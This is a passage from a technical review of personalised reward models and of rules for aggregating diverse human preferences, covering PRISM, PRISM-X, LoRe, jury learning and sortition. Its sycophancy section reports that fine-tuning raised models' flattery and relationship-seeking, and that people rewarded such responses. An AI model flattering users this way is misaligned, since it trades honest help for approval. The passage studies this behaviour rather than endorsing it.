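A penalty that was too strong could have produced this result by keeping the personal weights close to zero. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and the personal weights made no measurable difference with any of them. The weights also didn't help the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs each. In another check, the researchers split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a model to each. The population weights from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own weights.

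Personal weights did no better for new users. Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 annotators, froze the basis and population weights, and fitted a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from each new user | Population weights only | With fitted personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
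| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The losses with five and ten pairs probably result from too little shrinkage. A penalty suited to such small samples would have kept the deviations near zero and matched the population weights. Better tuning could remove the losses, but the results with 50 pairs don't suggest that it would produce a gain.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

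A null result is informative only if the method can detect personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues first tested this with 60 simulated users who judged responses from the same pool. Users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

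They then planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real embeddings. For each pair, they removed any existing preference along one direction and added one that gave two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, overall accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a personal preference of this kind.

The planted preference was very strong, though. The signal added to represent it was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for only about 1/64 of that difference's length, so the planted signal was roughly 32 times larger than the ordinary variation. The published results include an even stronger signal but none between zero and this one, so they don't show how weak a preference the method could detect.

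Eldagla and colleagues accept that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences that this kind of model can't represent. The embeddings came from a pooled reward model, which may have discarded features on which people differ. Personal weights could also improve the predicted probabilities without changing which response scores higher, in which case accuracy would stay the same. The ±0.0019 covers variation between training runs and basis sizes, but not the uncertainty from sampling only 200 people.

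Still, Community Alignment should have been a good dataset for personal weights. Its annotators made many judgements and chose between deliberately varied responses, so the result is hard to explain by a lack of data or by responses being too similar.

### The error behind LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues had reported a much larger effect. For new PRISM participants, LoRe was 71.0% accurate and the pooled model was 61.0% accurate, although participants supplied an average of fewer than four examples each.

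When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce LoRe's results, they found an error in its released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The test data had the same flaw, so a model could pick the right response by avoiding the brackets, without learning anything about preferences. With both responses formatted alike, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the public reward model.

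The error doesn't explain the exact published figure of 71.0%, which is far below 98%, but the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that it had affected their numbers. The code had a second mistake. LoRe can penalize moving away from the public reward model's output weights, but the code used a column from an unrelated internal layer instead of those weights.

On Community Alignment, with these errors corrected, LoRe scored about three points below the public reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of the test choices, so it had mostly memorised the training data. Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also found that LoRe doesn't help on PRISM, where it was less accurate than the pooled model for new participants. Both teams did find a small gain on TL;DR.

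### A blind test with returning participants

Predicting old choices is an indirect test of personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back after two years to use models trained on their own earlier ratings. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries, and each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B in its public form
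- a pooled model, fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a personalised model, fine-tuned on the same ratings with P-RLHF's learned vector for each user
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant in its instructions

Participants wrote an opening message, read one response from each of four models and picked a favourite. They talked with all four for at least two minutes, then ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing that was absent from the original data.

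| Model | Chosen first after one response | Average rating, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning on human ratings clearly helped, but about three-quarters of the improvement in the average rating came from pooled ratings. The personal vectors have a small effect, if any. The personalised model's 1.5-point lead in ratings was statistically significant, but its lead in final rankings was not, and its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

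The pooled model may already have adapted to people through their messages. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn that pattern from pooled data without any information about who is asking. This might have narrowed the gap between the two fine-tuned models.

The prompted model's poor results are weaker evidence about prompting in general, because the researchers used open models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and did not optimise the instructions. Its first responses were also shorter, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. The odds that participants would choose a response were 57% higher for each additional 100 characters. After adjustment for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant.

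PRISM-X tests policies and never scores a separate reward model, because P-RLHF trains the policy directly on people's choices. A conditioned reward model could predict choices slightly better and still have little effect on what a policy writes. The result also covers only one of the conditioned designs, so it gives little evidence about whether a mixture or an inferred user variable would do better.

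### Sycophancy

Human approval is also an imperfect measure of whether a model serves its users well. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the models' behaviour on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) by 0.63 points.

With response length and the other graded traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.3 points higher, and an extra point of relationship-seeking with one 1.1 points higher. The association was larger for specific, tailored content, at 4.9 points. These are correlations, but they are consistent with people rewarding flattery in short conversations and training then producing more of it.

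The analysis of these traits groups the personalised and pooled models together, so it doesn't show whether personal vectors make sycophancy worse. It does show a problem that conditioning can't solve, because a reward model that perfectly predicts each person's immediate choices would also learn how much flattery each person likes.

### Language models in the role of users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics and written statements about their values and preferences. The simulated rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two versions of the test. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer:

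| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant's ranking |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The last row also shows how inconsistent real people are. Even when participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, the conversation they rated highest was not the one they ranked first almost a third of the time.

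GPT-4o was biased toward the model in the first position. After holding its own conversations, it ranked that model best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7.2%, although the order was random. Participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. GPT-4o also wrote far more polished messages than participants did and avoided some sensitive subjects that they raised, such as abortion.

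Sycophancy also developed differently with real and simulated users. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted more sycophancy from the other. When GPT-4o became more sycophantic in simulated conversations, the model simulating the user became less so. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with people.

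These findings weaken earlier PRISM results that used language models to simulate participants, including the results for P-RLHF and PReF. More advanced simulators might do better, since Kirk and colleagues tested only a common and fairly simple approach.

Simulations can still be useful for comparing methods on average. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested UserAlign, a method that asks a user a few questions before choosing a response. UserAlign beat a rival method both with simulated users and with 960 people recruited online. But both methods learned from the user's answers, so the comparison doesn't measure the gain over a pooled model.

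### Stable differences that are hard to estimate

People may want different things even when the gains are small. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had also said how important they considered seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. The researchers compared responses to the same prompt and estimated how much each of 12 measurable text features affected the ratings.

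Length, which was not in the survey, had the largest effect. A response one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.6 more points out of 100. Participants' stated priorities did not reliably predict how they weighted the text features designed to match them. For example, someone who said they valued creativity might not give higher scores to responses with a varied vocabulary.

Part of the mismatch came from measurement. People who said they valued a quality did tend to give higher ratings to language models that other participants considered strong on it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ones. This suggests that a developer who wants a written condition could ask about concrete features such as length, rather than relying only on a list of abstract values.

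Participants also differed consistently in how they weighted some features. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal. But the median participant had only six conversations, which leaves little data for estimating a typical person's preference.

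Chen and colleagues tested how well individual weights could be recovered by estimating them separately from two random halves of each person's conversations. Averaged over the features, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. The correlations were also below 0.05 in simulations where people had stable differences as large as those the team had estimated. A model can therefore fail to find useful personal weights in PRISM even though people differ.

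The effect on prediction was correspondingly small. A pooled linear model ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and the researchers measured how much each kind of extra information changed this:

| Change to the pooled linear model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
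| Add personal feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Replace it with a stronger pooled model | +1.11 |

Written feedback was the only kind of personal information for which the gain's 95% confidence interval lay above zero, and with 12 comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. Personal feature weights slightly reduced the error in predicted ratings. As in Raj's study, information about a person helped predict how high their ratings would be, but not which response they would prefer.

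Hand-designed text features can't capture everything people care about, so a neural network might extract more from the same conversations. But this analysis and Reward Basis Decomposition reached similar results with very different models.

### Why other papers report gains on PRISM

Several conditioned models have beaten a pooled model on PRISM, though usually by a small margin. Changes that use no personal information can have larger effects:

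| Change | Gain on PRISM, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fit one shared direction to PRISM instead of using a public reward model (Eldagla and colleagues) | 4.3 |
| Fine-tune a pooled model with 7 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion (Raj) | About 3 |
| Variational reward factorization instead of a pooled model (Lee and colleagues) | 1.4 |
| A stronger pooled model (Chen and colleagues) | 1.1 |
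| Meta Reward Modeling instead of a pooled model (Cai and colleagues) | 0.7 |

A conditioned model trained on PRISM will look impressive compared with a public reward model that wasn't trained on it, even if the conditioning has no effect. The fair baseline is a pooled model with the same training data, base model and amount of tuning.

Comparisons with a pooled judge should also control for extra computation. P-GenRM, the model from Zhang and colleagues that writes a description of the user before scoring, gains about 3% when it generates several scoring schemes and averages the results. Some of these schemes use the preferences of similar users. But averaging can also make a judge more accurate when it has no information about the user, so the pooled judge should average as many scores.

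The studies also divide the data differently. Raj tested the pooled model on participants who were absent from training. Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues let new participants supply some choices before testing, while Chen and colleagues tested on held-out conversations from each person. Pooled accuracy ranges from about 60% to 66% across these studies. Lee and colleagues' conditioned model reached 61.6% for new participants, better than their own pooled model but below the other studies' pooled scores. Its gain might shrink with a stronger base model.

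Preprocessing probably doesn't explain the remaining gains. Cai and colleagues followed LoRe's choice of data and embeddings, but their PRISM accuracies are all between 59% and 66%, far below the near-perfect scores that the formatting error can produce. Lee and colleagues trained on the text itself and got similarly modest results.

A more plausible reason for the difference is that some models can represent preferences that others can't. Reward Basis Decomposition gives each person one linear direction in a frozen embedding. If someone wants short answers to factual questions but long ones about personal problems, that direction can represent the preference only if the embedding already combines length with the type of question. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model and used non-linear output layers, so their model could learn such combinations. Their gain may come partly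 from capturing personal preferences that the linear method missed.

The gain may also come from better shared training. Without its adjustment for disagreement between basis functions, Lee and colleagues' method reached 58.2% accuracy on PRISM, below the pooled model's 60.1%. Without its learned starting weights, which are the same for everyone, Cai and colleagues' method also did worse than their pooled model. Both experiments remove part of the training procedure, so they don't isolate the value of knowing the user. A more direct test would keep each trained model unchanged, give every participant the same weights, and measure how far accuracy falls.

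## Who sets the condition when the model is used?

A conditioned reward model returns a score r(x, y, c) for any condition c it accepts, whether c describes the user, somebody else or a whole country. The scores don't determine which condition to apply, so somebody would still have to choose it even if the model predicted everyone's choices perfectly.

For a private chatbot, the obvious choice is to condition the reward model on the user's own preferences. The developer then scores responses for the person who will read them and never has to compare that person's rewards with anyone else's.

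Other systems have to give everybody the same response. A moderation filter either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot needs default behaviour for users it has no information about. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) add in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single policy may be better when truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In these cases, a conditioned reward model still gives each response several scores, so the developer needs a rule for combining them.

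### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three groups of equal size have these rewards for three responses:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Response B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.00 | 1 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |

If everyone votes for the response they score highest, A wins with two-thirds of the vote. B has the highest average reward. C gives its worst-off group a higher reward than A or B gives theirs, so it wins under max–min, the rule MaxMin-RLHF uses.

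Some rules fall between the average and max–min. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses a standard family of rules that sum v^(1−α)/(1−α) over the groups, where v is a group's reward and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the rule sums the rewards. At α = 1, the formula becomes a sum of logarithms, which ranks responses by the product of the groups' rewards (Nash welfare). As α grows, the rule approaches max–min. In the example, B wins at α = 0 and α = 1, and C wins at α = 2.

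In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), the developer sets the condition at deployment. The reward model takes a question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement, and predicts how much that person would agree with the statement. The system generates 16 candidates and picks the one that scores best for the group under a rule set by the parameter α. Changing α can therefore change the statement without further training.

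The weight given to each group matters as much as the rule. If groups 1 and 2 are each 40% of the population and group 3 is 20%, A wins with an average of 3.2 to B's 2.6. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* points out that giving every party equal weight is itself a normative choice.

### Are the rewards on the same scale?

These calculations assume that a reward of 4 means the same thing in every group, which comparisons can't establish.

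As with MaxMin-RLHF, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. Adding 3 to all of group 3's rewards raises every response's average by 1, so B still has the highest average. But the lowest rewards become 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so max–min now picks A instead of C. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules that score a response using only the groups' rewards for that response, only weighted sums (plus a constant) give the same ranking whatever constants are added to the groups' rewards. This excludes max–min and Nash welfare. Shirali and colleagues favour the plain average over users because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

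The average also has a scale problem, because a reward gap depends on how consistently people answer as well as how much they care. If group 3's members cared half as much as their gaps suggest but answered twice as consistently, their comparisons would look the same. Halving their rewards to correct for this gives averages of 2.67 for A, 2.17 for B and 1.67 for C, so A wins instead of B. Without the correction, careful annotators influence the average more than careless ones.

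*Policy Aggregation* (2024) considers it crucial that a rule's result not change when a person's rewards are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them, and criticises Nash welfare and max–min for failing this test. A majority vote passes, but only because it ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) attributes a classic argument for adding up people's utilities to Harsanyi. The argument assumes that individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. To compute that sum, a developer still needs to put the utilities on a common scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

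### What VPL's scaling solves

Poddar and colleagues encountered a practical form of this problem with VPL. The reward scales for different values of the user vector z varied widely, which made it harder to train one policy for many users. Their solution was to replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data:

r_scaled(A, z) = average over B of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

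This formula cancels constants and keeps every user's scaled rewards between 0 and 1. In the robot tests, the scaling improved the trained policies.

Scaling the rewards doesn't make them comparable in the way the average requires. A reward gap of 5 corresponds to a 99.3% probability of being preferred and a gap of 10 to 99.995%, so a response that matters enormously to someone scores barely higher than one they merely prefer reliably. The scaled rewards still depend on how consistently people answer.

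If a developer averages the scaled rewards over the population, they get the same ranking as from an ideal pooled model, even though they trained a conditioned one. This is because a response's average scaled reward is its average win rate in the whole population, which is its Borda count. In the three-group example, comparing each response with the other two gives averages of 0.60 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.36 for C. The scaling is useful for training a policy that serves each user by their own reward, but it doesn't determine how to choose one response for everyone.

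### What data reveal the average reward?

Even if everyone is equally consistent, anonymous comparisons don't reveal which response has the higher average reward. In the example, a randomly chosen person picks A over B 56% of the time, although B's average is higher. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result from Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of how rewards affect choices.

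If the data link two judgements by the same person, a developer can estimate how much the reward gap varies between people and partly correct for it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, in some simplified models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences. A developer could then apply any of the rules above, although max–min would still need a common zero point.

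With a judgement from every type of user on every pair, the average can be learned exactly. Suppose one person from each of the three groups compares A and B. Their reward gaps, A minus B, are +1, +3 and −5. The odds that all three pick A rather than all three picking B are

e^(1 + 3 − 5) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

The exponent is the sum of the gaps, so dividing the log odds by three gives the average gap, −0.33. This is the right answer, but the three people agree only 1.7% of the time, so the method discards 98.3% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of user, methods that train the policy directly on such data cannot avoid this waste.

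They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous judgements matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous judgements matched it on 93.9%. To get the unanimous data, they repeatedly sampled judgements on each pair until all three types agreed, which required more judgements than the anonymous data did.

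Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type of user, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data for the policy. This uses every judgement, and it is a good reason to train a conditioned reward model even when the final system will treat everyone alike.

Response times could provide some of the missing information without identifying anyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, b, in favour of one option. The evidence drifts towards an option at a rate v, which represents how much better that option is for them. The chance of choosing it is σ(2bv), so choices reveal only the product of b and v. Someone with b = 1 and v = 1 and someone with b = 2 and v = 0.5 both choose the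 better option 88% of the time, but the second person takes four times as long on average.

If everyone has the same threshold, their values of v are on a common scale, and the method can recover the average v from a single choice and response time per person. If thresholds differ, a cautious person who cares a lot can look like someone who barely cares. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real choices between payments at different times. It may be harder to apply to chatbot responses, because people also need time to read them, and the standard preference datasets don't record response times.

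### An operator picks the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a system specify whose judgements count. The operator fills a jury of, say, twelve seats by listing characteristics for each juror, such as gender, race or political affiliation. The system finds matching annotators in its training data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for many randomly drawn juries with the same composition and returns the median result. Operators can vary the composition by topic, for example by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights. They can also ask for the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision.

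The jury model has a learned vector for each annotator and for each demographic group. Its training data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. On new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version that used only annotators' demographic groups and 0.90 for a pooled model. The pooled model's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the jury model's errors were similar (0.65 and 0.62). Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person is, which wouldn't help a reward model compare two responses.

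Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and analysed the 16 usable responses. Compared with the annotators in the training data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, using these juries changed 13.6% of the pooled classifier's decisions. The changed decisions tended to involve more divisive comments. Two annotators disagreed on these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others. The jury model's average error for the selected jurors was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the pooled model.

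The experiment shows that the choice of jury affects a substantial number of decisions, but not that the new decisions are better. The moderators deliberately gave more seats to groups that the sample comments targeted, but another operator could exclude those groups. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could blame its juries for unpopular decisions. They recommend publishing each jury's composition so people affected can object.

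### A lottery picks the panel

A lottery gives the operator less control over who is selected. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) adapt sortition, the method citizens' assemblies use to draw representative panels at random. From 1,394 PRISM participants, they drew 145 who approximately matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The lottery is also designed to avoid giving anyone a very small chance of selection.

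The "Hard Panel" policy learned only from these 145 people. The "Soft Panel" policy used everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of being on a panel. For evaluation, GPT-5.2 used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write to rank the policies' answers to 3,000 questions.

| Llama 3.1 8B policies | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel against training on everyone | 61.8% |
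| Soft Panel against training on everyone | 52.0% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's own US-representative sample | 57.6% |

It is unclear how much of the Hard Panel's advantage comes from being representative. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's average over all possible panels, yet the Soft Panel gained only two points over an even split. The Hard Panel result comes from a single draw, and its policy was trained on each comparison about 20 times, versus twice for the policy trained on everyone. Shorter training didn't change how the policies ranked, but the panel could still have been a lucky draw. The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

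These policies aren't conditioned on a user. The lottery determines before training whose preferences count, so changing the target population means training again. With a conditioned reward model, a developer could use the same selection probabilities as weights when averaging people's scores, and change the weights later.

### What are the annotators for?

A panel drawn by lottery makes sense if annotators represent the public, but developers often recruit them for other reasons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning that the developer has reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

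| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | Who should set the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Usually as error | The developer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that some are mistaken | The developer, favouring expertise |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its views | As part of the result | The developer, to match the community |
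| Authority | A random, representative group | By a rule that people can accept as fair | The group or its agreed procedure |

The last column applies Coyne's distinctions to a conditioned reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project is an example of extension, because the researchers trained labelers to agree with them. Conditioning on individual labelers in that project would mostly reproduce the ways they departed from the intended standard.

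Coyne classes jury learning as authority, but this fits awkwardly with the paper's own account, in which annotators get their authority from being a random or representative group and from the developer's consent to be bound by their decisions. An operator who picks the jurors and can replace them after an unwelcome verdict has given up very little control. Sortition better meets the requirement for a random or representative group, although the developer still chooses the target population and the quotas. Coyne warns that developers who present their own choices as those of experts or the public can seem to pass on responsibility that they have kept.

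The right role also depends on the question. Coyne would leave tone largely to the developer, rely on evidence for medication doses and for what a community finds offensive, and give a representative group authority over whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. A developer could let each user set the tone without letting the same condition change the recommended dose. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. When those qualities conflict, the developer would need to decide how much each one counts, or leave that decision to experts or the public.
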